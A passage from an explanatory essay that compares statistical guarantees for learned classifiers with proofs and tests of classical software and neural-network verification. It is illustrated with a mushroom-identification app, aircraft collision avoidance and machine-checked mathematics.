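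*Multicalibration*, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies the same idea to probabilities. If the app reports a 10% chance that a mushroom is poisonous, multicalibration requires that about 10% of the mushrooms with that report are poisonous, both overall and within each group on the developers' list, such as mushrooms photographed in poor light. An algorithm looks for a group in which a reported probability is wrong on average, corrects those reports, and repeats.

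This process has to end, because each correction lowers the app's mean squared error by the share of photographs it affects times the square of the correction. If the developers correct only slices that make up at least 1% of photographs and are off by at least 10 percentage points, each correction lowers the error by at least 0.0001. The error starts at 1 or less, so there can be at most 10,000 corrections. A slice as rare as death caps would be too small to correct with these thresholds, and correcting smaller slices requires more labelled photographs.

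Guarantees are hardest to provide for species with few photographs. If the calibration sample contains one photograph of a species, it can support a rate of at most 1/2 for that species. With 120 such species, a 99% guarantee for each would put all 120 on every list. Tiffany Ding and colleagues proposed in 2023 that developers pool classes whose scores have similar distributions and calibrate each pool. The guarantee then averages over the pool, so the lists could still omit the same species every time it appears.

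Calibration also can't add a species that the network has no label for. If 1.2% of photographs show species missing from the training sample, the lists can contain the correct species for at most 98.8% of photographs, unless "some other species" counts as an answer.

Lee and Ren weaken the target instead of choosing separate groups. They consider *local* failure rates. For the app, a local failure rate would be how often the lists omit the correct species for photographs similar to a given one. A marginal guarantee limits the average of these rates, while their main method limits the root mean square, which gives more weight to very high rates. With a limit of 1%, a marginal guarantee allows the lists to fail every time on 1% of photographs, but a root mean square guarantee allows this on only 0.01%. Lists that always omitted the death cap would exceed the root mean square limit if the photographs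 most similar to a death cap mostly showed other death caps. In simulations and on a dataset about abalone, Lee and Ren's method controlled local failure rates well, and where ordinary conformal ranges already worked, its ranges were no wider.

Developers can also measure how much the reliability of their finished lists varies between inputs. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) describes training a second classifier to predict from each input whether the list contains the correct answer. If this classifier does better than a constant prediction of the target rate, the true rate must differ from the target for some inputs, and the improvement gives a lower limit on the average gap. In one artificial example, the estimated gap was 7.6 percentage points for an ordinary conformal method. Unlike checking groups separately, this approach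 doesn't need many examples from each group, but the result is again an average, so omitting the death cap every time would add only about 0.1 percentage points to it.

The table compares these guarantees, using a rate of 99% for the lists. Except for the guarantee that the never-wrong learner makes no errors, they all require the examples to come from the same population as the photographs in use, or from the same part of it.

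| Guarantee | Data needed | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Low error rate among the app's answers | A random test sample, with the threshold fixed beforehand | Errors with high scores, possibly including every death cap |
| No errors among the answers | Correctly labelled examples, and a class that contains a perfect rule | Inputs on which the surviving rules disagree, possibly all new ones |
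| Correct species listed for 99% of all photographs | At least 99 random photographs | Possibly every photograph of species that together make up less than 1% |
| "Death cap" listed for 99% of death caps | At least 99 death caps | Unusual death caps, such as young ones |
| Correct species listed for 99% of a pool of rare species | At least 99 photographs from the pool | Possibly any one species in the pool |
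| Accurate probabilities within each chosen group | Enough photographs for each group and reported probability | Groups that are too small or not on the list |
| 99% in every group that makes up at least 0.1% of photographs | At least 99,999 random photographs, and very long lists | Smaller groups |
| 99% for each single photograph | No amount is enough without further assumptions | Nothing, but the lists must name nearly every species |

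## How guarantees in classical software differ

Most ordinary software has no proof of correctness. Its developers rely on tests, just as the mushroom app's developers do, so it is less certain than it can look beside a learned rule's hedged guarantee. A proof would give a program a stronger guarantee than testing could give the app.

### Correct for every input

Suppose the app contains an alphabetical list of species and a routine that looks up names in it. The routine's *specification*, an exact statement of which outputs are correct for which inputs, is short. Given a sorted list and a name, the routine must return a position that holds the name, or "absent" if the name isn't in the list.

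*Binary search* does this by repeatedly halving the part of the list it still has to check.

1. Start with the whole list as the search range.
2. If the range is empty, return "absent".
3. Otherwise, compare the name with the entry in the middle of the range. If they match, return that position.
4. If the name comes later in the alphabet than the middle entry, drop that entry and everything before it from the range. If the name comes earlier, drop that entry and everything after it. Go back to step 2.

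The proof shows that one statement stays true throughout these steps: if the name is in the list, it is in the range. This is true at the start, when the range is the whole list. Step 4 keeps it true because if the middle entry comes too early in the alphabet, so does everything before it, and likewise for everything after a middle entry that comes too late. So when the range is empty, the name isn't in the list, and "absent" is correct. If the routine returns a position, it has just found the name there. The routine always stops because each pass removes at least one entry from the range.

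This proof covers every sorted list and every name, including those nobody has tried. According to *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989), Alan Turing and John von Neumann each used this method to prove a small program correct, long before Robert Floyd described it in general form in 1967.

The routine is correct only relative to its specification. If someone adds a species to the end of the list without re-sorting the list, the routine may return "absent" for a name that is on it. The routine still meets its specification, which covers only sorted lists.

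### Probably correct for every input

Encryption software needs large prime numbers, and checking a number by trying every possible divisor would take far too long. The *Miller–Rabin test* uses random choices instead. To test an odd number *n*, it first writes *n* − 1 as 2^*s* × *d*, where *d* is odd, and then runs several rounds. In each round, it picks a random whole number *a* between 2 and *n* − 2 and finds the remainder when *a*^*d* is divided by *n*. It then squares that remainder up to *s* − 1 times, dividing by *n* and keeping the remainder each time. The number *n* passes the round if the first remainder is 1 or if any of the remainders is *n* − 1.

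A prime passes every round of the Miller–Rabin test. Michael Rabin proved in 1980 that an odd composite number passes for at most a quarter of the possible choices of *a*. For example, 221 is 13 × 17, and 220 is 2^2 × 55. If *a* is 2, dividing *a*^55 and *a*^110 by 221 leaves remainders of 128 and 30, so 221 fails the round and must be composite. If *a* is 21, the remainders are 200 and 220, so 221 passes. It passes for only four of the 218 possible choices.

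A composite number therefore has at most a 4^−40 chance, or about one in 10^24, of passing 40 independent rounds. This bound holds for every composite number because the probability comes from the program's random choices, so even someone trying to fool the test can't exceed it by choosing an unusual number. Running another 40 rounds lowers the bound to 4^−80.

Like δ, this figure is easy to misread. It is the chance that a composite number passes, not the chance that a number that passed is composite. The difference rarely matters here because about one in 355 random odd 1,024-bit numbers is prime, so fewer than one in 10^21 of those that pass would be composite.

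The program has to choose the values of *a* at random. If it used the same 40 values every time, the same composite numbers would always pass, and rerunning the test would not catch them. In 1995 François Arnault constructed a 397-digit composite number that passes for every prime value of *a* below 307.

### Correct for most inputs

We can now write the three guarantees side by side. For a verified program,

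for every input *x*: the output is correct.

For the Miller–Rabin test with 40 rounds,

for every number *x*: P[ the output is wrong ] ≤ 4^−40, over the program's random choices.

For a learned rule *h* with a PAC guarantee,

P[ error rate of *h* ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ, over the training sample.

The phrase "for every input" is missing from the last line. The error rate is itself a probability over inputs, so a rule can meet the guarantee and still misclassify particular photographs every time.

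| | Inputs covered | Source of chance | Effect of running it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified program | Every input in the specification | None | The same correct answer |
| Miller–Rabin test | Every odd number above 3 | The program's random choices | A smaller chance of error |
| Learned rule | Most of the population | The training sample and the choice of input | The same answer, right or wrong |

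A user can apply the 4^−40 limit to the number she has just tested, but she can't apply ε to a single photograph in the same way, however small ε is. By the zero-failure rule, the developers would need to test about 3.6 × 10^24 photographs without an error to show that the app's error rate is below 4^−40, and that rate would still be an average over photographs.

### Why learned rules lack a specification

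The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* advises in its *Introduction* that if you can devise a solution that works 100% of the time, "you typically should not be worrying about machine learning". In its example of an online shop, the developers can write a rule for each event, such as a customer adding an item to the basket, and then go through edge cases, such as a customer trying to pay for an empty basket.

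The same chapter contrasts this with a phone that listens for a word such as "Alexa". As with mushrooms, people recognise the word easily, but nobody knows how to write a rule for detecting it in the roughly 44,000 measurements a microphone takes each second.

Learned rules usually lack a specification because developers turn to learning when they can't write one. The mushroom app's labelled photographs are a partial substitute, since they define the correct answer for those photographs but not for any others. A proof needs a definition that covers the other inputs too. Arithmetic has one, because the correct answer to every sum is exactly defined, so Papazov and colleagues could prove results about programs extracted from networks that had learned arithmetic.

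Classical programs often lack a precise specification too. Compilers translate the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) explain that verification tools can't find many compiler bugs because nobody has written down exactly what the relevant parts of the compiler should do.

### Testing a program is also induction

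Developers usually test classical software instead of proving it correct. If a search routine gives the right answer for 1,000 lists, they infer that it will do so for other lists, but as Hume argued, past cases don't guarantee new ones. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, points out that this inference is riskier for programs than for many physical things. After a short drive, an experienced motorist can predict how a car will cope with a steep hill, whereas a program that has worked on many inputs can fail on another because of a seemingly trivial difference.

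About 40 years ago, Elaine Weyuker, and separately Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin, connected testing with learning. In their view, a set of tests is adequate if a learner could use the results to infer an accurate model of the program. In *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*, Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024) used this idea to calculate how many random tests are enough.

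Inferring everything a program does is usually too difficult, so Walkinshaw and colleagues recorded only which blocks of its code each test ran. A given block might run in every test, in no test, or in some tests but not others. For a program with *n* blocks, this gives 3^*n* possible descriptions, which are much like Valiant's checklists. The counting argument then gives the number of tests:

*m* ≥ ( *n* ln 3 + ln(1/δ) ) / ε.

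Their example is a program with 16 blocks that classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides. With ε and δ both at 10%, the formula gives 199 tests. They chose each length at random from 1 to 10. The first three tests ran every reachable block except the one for equilateral triangles, which didn't run until test 112.

That block could have gone untested. One random triangle in 100 has three equal sides, so 199 tests have about a 14% chance of including none. If the lengths ranged from 1 to 100, the chance would be 98%. The formula would still give 199 tests, because a PAC guarantee doesn't depend on the distribution of inputs.

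The guarantee holds even when the tests miss the block. With at least 90% probability, at most 10% of further tests would run a block that no earlier test had run, or skip one that every earlier test had run. So ε limits how often new tests would do either, but not how much code remains untested. Half of a program could run only on an input that occurs once in a million tests. A training sample can omit young death caps for the same reason.

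In practice, such programs seem to be uncommon. Walkinshaw and colleagues tried the formula on 7,198 units of Java code, of which about 5% crashed or ran out of time or memory. For 99.7% of the rest, doubling the recommended number of tests changed the share of statements that ran by no more than 10 percentage points. The researchers suspect the exceptions contain large sections that run only under rare conditions. The comparison can't reveal code that both sets of tests missed.

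They then planted small faults in the code, and the tests exposed a similarly stable share of them. But running a line of code doesn't show that it is correct, so the formula estimates when random tests will stop reaching much new code, not when the program is free of bugs. It also requires testers to keep drawing inputs from the same distribution, so they can't aim new tests at blocks that the old ones missed. For a program with a million statements, the formula gives about 11 million tests at the same settings. That is feasible for some software, and a NASA team testing flash storage ran 3.5 billion tests.

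A tested program and the mushroom app can therefore have the same kind of guarantee, because the developers of either can count errors on random inputs and compute a test-set bound. The program's developers have an advantage because they can read its code, which may show that it treats a large group of inputs the same way. One test can then give them evidence about the whole group.

### How verified software has performed

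The best-known verified program may be seL4, a *kernel*, the central part of an operating system, which keeps other programs from interfering with each other. Klein et al. (2009) proved that its 8,700 lines of C code do only what the specification allows. Writing the code, including a prototype, took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, including roughly nine spent on tools and methods that other projects could reuse.

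The proof revealed bugs that ordinary use had missed. Before the team began verifying the C code, student projects and work on a version for another type of processor had uncovered 16 defects. Verification uncovered another 144. An earlier stage of the proof, which compared a detailed design with the specification, led to about 500 changes, about half of them related to bugs in the algorithms or design.

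The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use since the team completed the proof in 2009. In the same period, people found defects in unverified versions, such as those for several processor cores, and in every class of unverified code that the verified versions rely on, including the code that starts the system. The same developers wrote both kinds of code. This is the project's own account, but it is the pattern we would expect if the proof works.

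Yang and colleagues provide independent evidence from compilers. Their program Csmith writes random C programs, each with only one correct result, then runs them through several compilers and compares the results. If two results differ, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

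One of these was CompCert, much of which is proven to preserve the behavior of the programs it translates. Csmith found six bugs in its front end that produced wrong results. The front end reads the source code and had no proof at the time. In one case, a comparison that should have given 1 gave 0. Two more bugs arose because CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction, so CompCert could produce instructions that the processor doesn't have. A separate program rejected them before they could run.

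The other compilers also had bugs in the "middle end", which rearranges code to make it faster and accounted for 49 of the 79 bugs in GCC. Yang and colleagues found none in CompCert's middle end. By early 2011, its development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong translations, even after about six years of processor time.

Csmith didn't test programs with text strings or decimal numbers. It later found more problems in CompCert. In a comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, someone who appears to be one of CompCert's developers mentions missing cases in which a later version stopped with an internal error. Such failures are inconvenient but consistent with the proof, which covers only the translations that CompCert completes.

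Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern in three verified systems that coordinate several computers. They found 16 bugs, most of them caused by wrong assumptions about the unverified components around the verified code, and two of them in the specifications, according to Colyer's summary in *An empirical study on the correctness of formally verified distributed systems*. They spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols and found none, according to a passage quoted by Faria (2017) in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*.

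Klein and his co-workers agreed that such a proof shows only that a program has exactly the same bugs as its specification, but said that the specification is a third of the size of the C code and easier to reason about. People can check that shorter document against what they want from seL4, but the mushroom app's developers have no such document.

### Whether a proof can cover a machine

The philosopher James Fetzer objected to the idea of proving programs correct in *Program verification* (1988). He accepted that we can prove things about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but argued that a running program is a physical process, and that we can learn how physical things behave only from experience. He concluded that verification can't be a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance, even in theory.

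Binary search is an example of the gap. In his book *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley proved the correctness of a version that found the middle of the range by adding the positions of the two ends and halving the sum. In a list of more than about a billion entries, the sum can exceed the largest number a 32-bit integer can hold, and the computer then gets a negative result. Joshua Bloch, who had written the same bug into Java's standard library, reported in 2006 that it had gone unnoticed there for about nine years. The proof above has the same gap, because it assumes the routine can find the middle.

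Ten researchers protested in a letter printed in *Editorial Process Verification* (1989) that Fetzer was attacking a straw man, since he had cited nobody who claimed an absolute guarantee about programs running on hardware. They added that his argument would count equally against most of theoretical computer science. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had made such claims. In his view, a proof can be conclusive about an abstract structure but not about a physical system, and people should not pursue verification believing otherwise.

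Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a much shorter reply. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If every program satisfies the specification, the proof takes one step, so verification is clearly possible. This refutes the claim that nobody can verify a program, but such a proof would be no use to anyone running the program.

Paulson's more helpful reply compares verification to physics, where theorems are also about models. Newton's laws are wrong about electrons, yet they are accurate enough to land people on the moon. He writes that Fetzer's argument works only against somebody who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary.

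seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which its proofs hold. The proofs assume, for example, that the hardware works correctly, and that there are no errors in the code that starts the system or in about 340 lines of low-level code for one type of processor. If a cosmic ray changed the computer's memory, the proof's predictions would no longer hold. The project tests its assumptions about the hardware. It also tests the verified code to check that the specification describes what its developers intended.

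Fetzer was right that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, but developers can reduce their number. The 2009 seL4 proof assumed that the compiler was correct. For some processors, the team can now check the compiler's output, so they no longer need that assumption.

His objection also applies to learned rules, since the phone running the mushroom app can malfunction, so the two guarantees still differ. Besides examining a list of assumptions, as they would for a verified program, someone who doubts the app must ask whether the rule itself gives the right answer.

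### Repairing a fault

Developers can often trace a fault in a classical program to a few lines of code. For example, a compiler checks that a change is safe before it rewrites code into a faster form. A mistake in one of these checks was the most common cause of the bugs that Yang and colleagues examined. Correcting the check fixes the fault for every program that ran into it, and the developers can read the corrected check to see which other programs it affects.

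GCC's and LLVM's developers fixed most of the bugs that Yang and colleagues reported, in LLVM's case often within hours. The researchers also ran a million random programs through successive versions of the two compilers, and crash rates were at least a thousand times lower in the best versions than in the worst. But GCC became less reliable with version 4.0.0, which made major changes to its internals. CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs partly by extending the proof to cover the number conversions that had caused trouble.

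When App B's developers discover that it classifies death caps as edible, they can't repair it in the same way, because the mistake isn't in any particular line, and usually not in any single weight. They would probably add photographs of death caps and retrain the app, which can change every weight and therefore its answers for other mushrooms.

Suppose the retrained app makes 45 errors on a test where the old one made 50. It may have corrected five errors and made no new ones, or corrected 25 and made 20 new ones. Researchers call the new errors *negative flips*. Even with a lower error rate, the new app could mislead a user who has learned which species the old one recognises reliably.

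When Feldman and Zhang removed memorized examples from the training data, the added errors were mostly on a small group of similar pictures. Adding death caps to the app's training data may likewise mostly affect how it classifies photographs of death caps and similar mushrooms. But the developers can't confirm this by reading the weights, so they have to test the retrained app on fresh photographs.

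Fixing a classical program can also introduce a bug, and if the program has no proof, its old test results don't strictly apply to the new version either. Its developers can at least inspect the change. If the program has a proof, a computer can check it again, and the check will fail until the developers deal with any part that no longer holds.

### Safety standards for learned components

Under traditional software safety standards, developers must write down requirements, trace each one to the code that meets it, and review that code. This doesn't work for a neural network, because its weights don't correspond to separate requirements. Testing alone can't make up for this where a standard requires less than one failure in a billion hours. Newer guidance focuses more on the data, the conditions of use and what happens after release.

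ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, covers AI in equipment on which people's safety depends. It sorts AI technology into three classes. In Class I, developers can apply existing safety standards. In Class II, those standards aren't enough, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary properties. In Class III, no known methods are sufficient. The report's guidance is not binding.

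ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Developers must derive requirements for the learned component from the safety requirements of the whole vehicle, and show that their data are suitable for training and testing it. They must also argue, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable, and plan for monitoring the component in use.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 for machine learning systems that assist people or work alongside them. Applicants should define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. They should also provide quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a rule may perform on new inputs than on the data its developers used. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

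The request for generalisation bounds makes learning theory part of aviation safety. For a large network, however, an applicant will generally get a tighter limit from a test-set bound that uses data from the stated operating conditions.

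## Putting proofs and checks around a learned rule

A learned rule that is right about most inputs can still be part of a system with a guarantee for every input. Developers can prove a property of the trained network, check each answer before anyone relies on it, or have a simpler program take over wherever the network might be unsafe. All of these methods need an exact statement of what is correct or safe, so they work better for controlling aircraft or doing arithmetic than for identifying mushrooms in photographs.

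### Proving a property of a trained network

A trained neural network is a fixed calculation, so we can prove things about it as we can about other programs. The simplest method is *interval bound propagation*, which takes a range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the range in which each result must lie.

Suppose a tiny network has one input, *x*, which measures how much someone has brightened a photograph of a death cap (or darkened it, if *x* is negative). Its two hidden neurons compute

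*a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, −*x*),

and it answers "poisonous" if the score 1.5 − *a* − *b* is above zero. We want to prove that it gives this answer for every *x* between −0.5 and 0.5. Over that range, *a* and *b* each lie between 0 and 0.5, so the score is at least 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. This short calculation covers infinitely many inputs.

If *x* can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the same method guarantees only that the score is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, so the proof fails. The property is still true, because one of the two neurons is always zero and the score never drops below 0.5. The method misses this because it bounds the two neurons separately. We can fix the proof by splitting the inputs into two cases. When *x* is between 0 and 1, *b* is zero, and when *x* is between −1 and 0, *a* is zero. In both cases, the method guarantees a score of at least 0.5.

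Each neuron of this kind is either on or off, and once we fix which neurons are on, the network is a linear formula. We can therefore settle any such question by checking each case separately, but *n* neurons can require up to 2^*n* cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) show in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all of them.

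### Keeping aircraft apart

Katz and colleagues tested their method on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. The system uses the distance, direction and speed of a nearby aircraft to choose one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The designers wanted to replace a 2 GB lookup table with 45 networks totaling less than 3 MB. Each network has five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice between the cases tested.

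Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, splits a neuron into two cases only when it has to, and it never had to split anywhere near all 300 at once. It proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the intruder is directly ahead. Another property took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. Reluplex also found an input on which one network contradicted the lookup table. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the team expected to remove it by retraining.

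Thirty-five of the 36 networks tested violated a property requiring that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. The team later decided that the fault was in the property and the networks' behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. Verification can show that a network violates a specification, but people have to decide which of the two is wrong.

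### What verifiers can prove now

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how much faster such tools have become. The ACAS Xu benchmark contains 186 questions. When researchers first tried them, some took days and others never finished. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per question, the best result was a full score. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, answered many of the questions in about two seconds. It splits cases as above but also tracks how neurons depend on each other, so it loses less information than interval bound propagation.

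The winner also proved all 18 properties set for an image classifier with 138 million weights. The properties covered changes ranging from a single pixel to every pixel.

For image classifiers, the usual property is *local robustness*. A rule *h* is locally robust at a photograph *x* if

*h*(*x*′) = *h*(*x*) for every *x*′ in which no colour value differs from that in *x* by more than ε.

This ε is a limit on changes to the picture, not an error rate. Developers can train networks to make robustness easier to prove, but this makes the networks less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained this way on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten categories) and TinyImageNet (200 categories). Colour values range from 0 to 255.

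| Photographs | Largest change to a colour value | Correctly labelled | Correctly labelled and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Ordinary networks label well over 90% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Even with the specially trained network in the first row, the verifier produced no result for 658 of 10,000 photographs within 1,000 seconds each.

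Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a required counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such answers, although its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system wrote it.

When a tool reports that a property is false, it must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it. It doesn't have to supply comparable evidence when it reports a proof, so a false report may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. On 200 questions about two small vision transformers, the tool ACT reported a proof every time, while the competition's winner reported 123. ACT may be better at this task, but a broken tool that always answered "proved" would have got the same score, because the benchmark's designers had removed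 most of the questions that have counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require proofs that others can check.

Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, while computers round the results. If an input is very close to the boundary between two labels, whether it counts as a counterexample can depend on the software that runs the network.

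### Robust but wrong

A local robustness proof doesn't show that the label is correct. If app B labels a photograph of a death cap "edible", a verifier might prove that the app gives every slightly altered version of the photograph the same label. The last column of the table counts only photographs that the network labels correctly, but somebody had to supply the correct labels. To extend that figure to the population, developers need a test-set bound, as they do for any other error rate.

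The proof also covers few photographs that anyone will take, because a second picture of the same mushroom from a slightly different angle will change many colour values by more than 2. Local robustness is mainly useful against somebody who alters a picture very slightly to fool the app.

The ACAS Xu properties are more useful because the inputs are physical quantities. Engineers can describe "a close intruder directly ahead" with limits on distance and angle, then prove something about every situation within those limits.

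Language is harder to describe in this way. One benchmark in the competition uses two small classifiers, one of which detects when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The verifier must then prove or disprove that the classifier gives the right label to every point in a box around several paraphrases of the sentence. The winner proved this for 418 boxes and disproved it for 662. But a box can contain points that no sentence produces, so a counterexample might never occur in practice. The next user's wording might also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

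### Checking every answer

The competition's organisers don't need to trust a tool that gives them a counterexample, because they can test the counterexample themselves. The same approach works for any problem whose answers are easier to check than to find. If a learned rule gives 13 × 17 as the factorisation of 221, anyone can check it by multiplying the two numbers.

If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, the rule's error rate affects only how long it takes to get a right one. A rule that is right 1% of the time needs 100 independent attempts on average, but the answer the checker accepts is still correct.

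This works only if the checker is almost perfect. Suppose each attempt is right with probability *s*, and the checker accepts every right answer but also accepts wrong ones with probability β. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then

(1 − *s*)β / ( *s* + (1 − *s*)β ).

If only 1% of the proposed answers are correct (*s*) and the checker accepts 1% of the wrong ones (β), about half of the accepted answers are wrong. Using one learned rule to check another may reduce errors, but it doesn't give the guarantee that a proof checker gives.

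### Models that prove their own answers

A model's average accuracy gives no guarantee for any particular input. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) makes this point and proposes training a model to give an answer and then convince a separate program, the verifier, that the answer is correct. The model does this through an *interactive proof*, in which the verifier can send it random questions.

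In a standard illustration, a friend tells a colour-blind man that two socks are different colours. The man holds the socks behind his back, swaps them or not at random, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the socks are identical, the friend can only guess, and has about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. So 20 right answers in a row can convince the man that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference himself.

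As Amit and colleagues define it, a *self-proving model* comes with two guarantees. One is about the model:

P[ the model's answer is correct and the verifier accepts it ] is high, over random inputs.

The other, called *soundness*, is about the verifier:

for every input and every wrong answer: P[ the verifier accepts ] is tiny, over the verifier's random choices.

The guarantee about the model is an average over the population, like the PAC guarantee, but the soundness guarantee applies to each input, as in the Miller–Rabin test. Soundness holds however badly the model was trained. If the model can't handle an input, the user gets a rejection instead of a wrong answer.

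Amit and colleagues trained a small language model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove that its answer was right. Such a proof can be very short. For 212 and 159, the greatest common divisor is 53. It divides both numbers, and any number that divides both must also divide their difference, which is 53, so no common divisor can be larger.

This approach needs a problem that has an exact definition of a correct answer and proofs that a program can check in reasonable time. The model also has to learn to write those proofs, and the theorems guaranteeing that training will succeed hold only under certain assumptions. Researchers are still developing the idea. For AI safety, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes using "doubly efficient" interactive proofs, in which producing a proof is feasible and checking it takes much less work than solving the problem.

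### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematics has exact definitions and good proof checkers, such as Lean. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues note that language models are too unreliable for much mathematical research, and that one way around this is to have them write proofs in a language like Lean's.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, presents results that a model found and OpenAI's staff helped to formalise in Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that each problem had been open for at least ten years, and that the Lean files do not contain "sorry", the word that marks a missing step. A mathematician can run the checker to see whether the proofs are valid, regardless of how often the model makes mistakes.

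Without such a proof, the model's error rate matters again. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presented a model's attempts at ten research problems and acknowledged that it is hard to establish whether such arguments are correct without expert review. Only some of the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 come with machine-checked proofs. The others may be just as good, but experts have to read them to find out.

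Even a checked proof may prove the wrong statement. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 is 0. The claim that *a* − *b* is never negative is false in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean would accept a complete proof of it if the person writing the formal statement declared *a* and *b* to be natural numbers. A statement can also be true only because nothing satisfies its conditions.

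Somebody therefore has to compare the formal statement, and the definitions it uses, with what mathematicians meant. Lean can't do this, but it usually takes much less work than checking the whole proof (the manuscript for the ten results has 249 pages).

### A simpler program in reserve

A mathematician can wait if the checker rejects a proof, but an aircraft's controller must respond immediately. Engineers can add a simple backup program that takes control whenever the learned rule might be unsafe, a design they call a *simplex architecture*.

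Suppose a learned rule drives a car at up to 20 metres per second, and the brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. The car then needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, plus 2 metres if the brakes take a tenth of a second to respond. A short program that brakes fully whenever an obstacle is 27 metres ahead will stop the car before it hits anything stationary. This proof doesn't depend on the learned rule's decisions, so it holds however badly the rule drives.

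The guarantee depends on the brakes and the sensors. If ice reduces the braking to 2 metres per second every second, the car needs 100 metres to stop and the program acts far too late. If a second learned rule detects obstacles, the program won't brake for any obstacle that rule misses.

Damour and colleagues (2021) apply the idea to collision avoidance in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. Before the system is in use, engineers identify the situations where the networks' advice differs from the lookup table's in a way that could be unsafe, and they keep the part of the table that covers those situations. In flight, a program checks whether the aircraft is in one of them. If it is, the program uses the stored part of the table; otherwise, it uses the networks. Pagetti (2023) describes the stored part as a safety net for when the networks don't reproduce the table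 well.

The design works because the table gives a definite answer to compare with the networks' advice. It saves memory only if the networks have few unsafe differences from the table, since each one adds to the part of the table that has to stay on board. The system is guaranteed only to be about as safe as the table. An analysis of the table from a related system, ACAS X, proved parts of it safe but found situations in which following its advice could bring two aircraft dangerously close.

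It isn't clear how widely engineers can use such backups. As part of a project on certification, AVSI, an aviation research body, asked whether simplex monitors can work for all machine learning.

### Why the mushroom app gets little help

The mushroom app's developers can't write down which pictures show poisonous mushrooms, so a verifier can only prove properties like local robustness.

They can't check the app's answers with a program either. They could have the app list features that justify "edible", such as ridges and the absence of a veil. A program could confirm that a mushroom with those features is a chanterelle, but not that the features are in the photograph. It would need another learned rule to check the photograph, and that rule could make the same mistakes as the app. An expert who examines the mushroom may be a much better checker, but she uses more than the photograph, and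 she can be wrong too.

A backup is easy to write, since the app can always answer "don't eat this", but deciding when to use it is hard. The car's program compares a distance with 27 metres. The app's program would have to recognise the photographs on which the network is unsafe, and nobody can describe those in terms of pixels. If the app always gave the backup answer, it would never tell anyone to eat a death cap, but it would also be useless for identifying edible mushrooms such as chanterelles.

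The app's developers can still prove that some parts of it behave as intended. For example, they could verify that it shows a warning whenever the network names a species with a deadly lookalike. The warning would then appear for every mushroom the network identifies as a chanterelle, including any death cap it mistakes for one, though the app would still give that death cap the wrong name.

### Guaranteed safe AI

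*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, 2024) proposes building much more capable AI systems around the same methods.

The proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks a proof that, if the world model is right, the system will meet the specification, either with certainty or with at least a stated probability.

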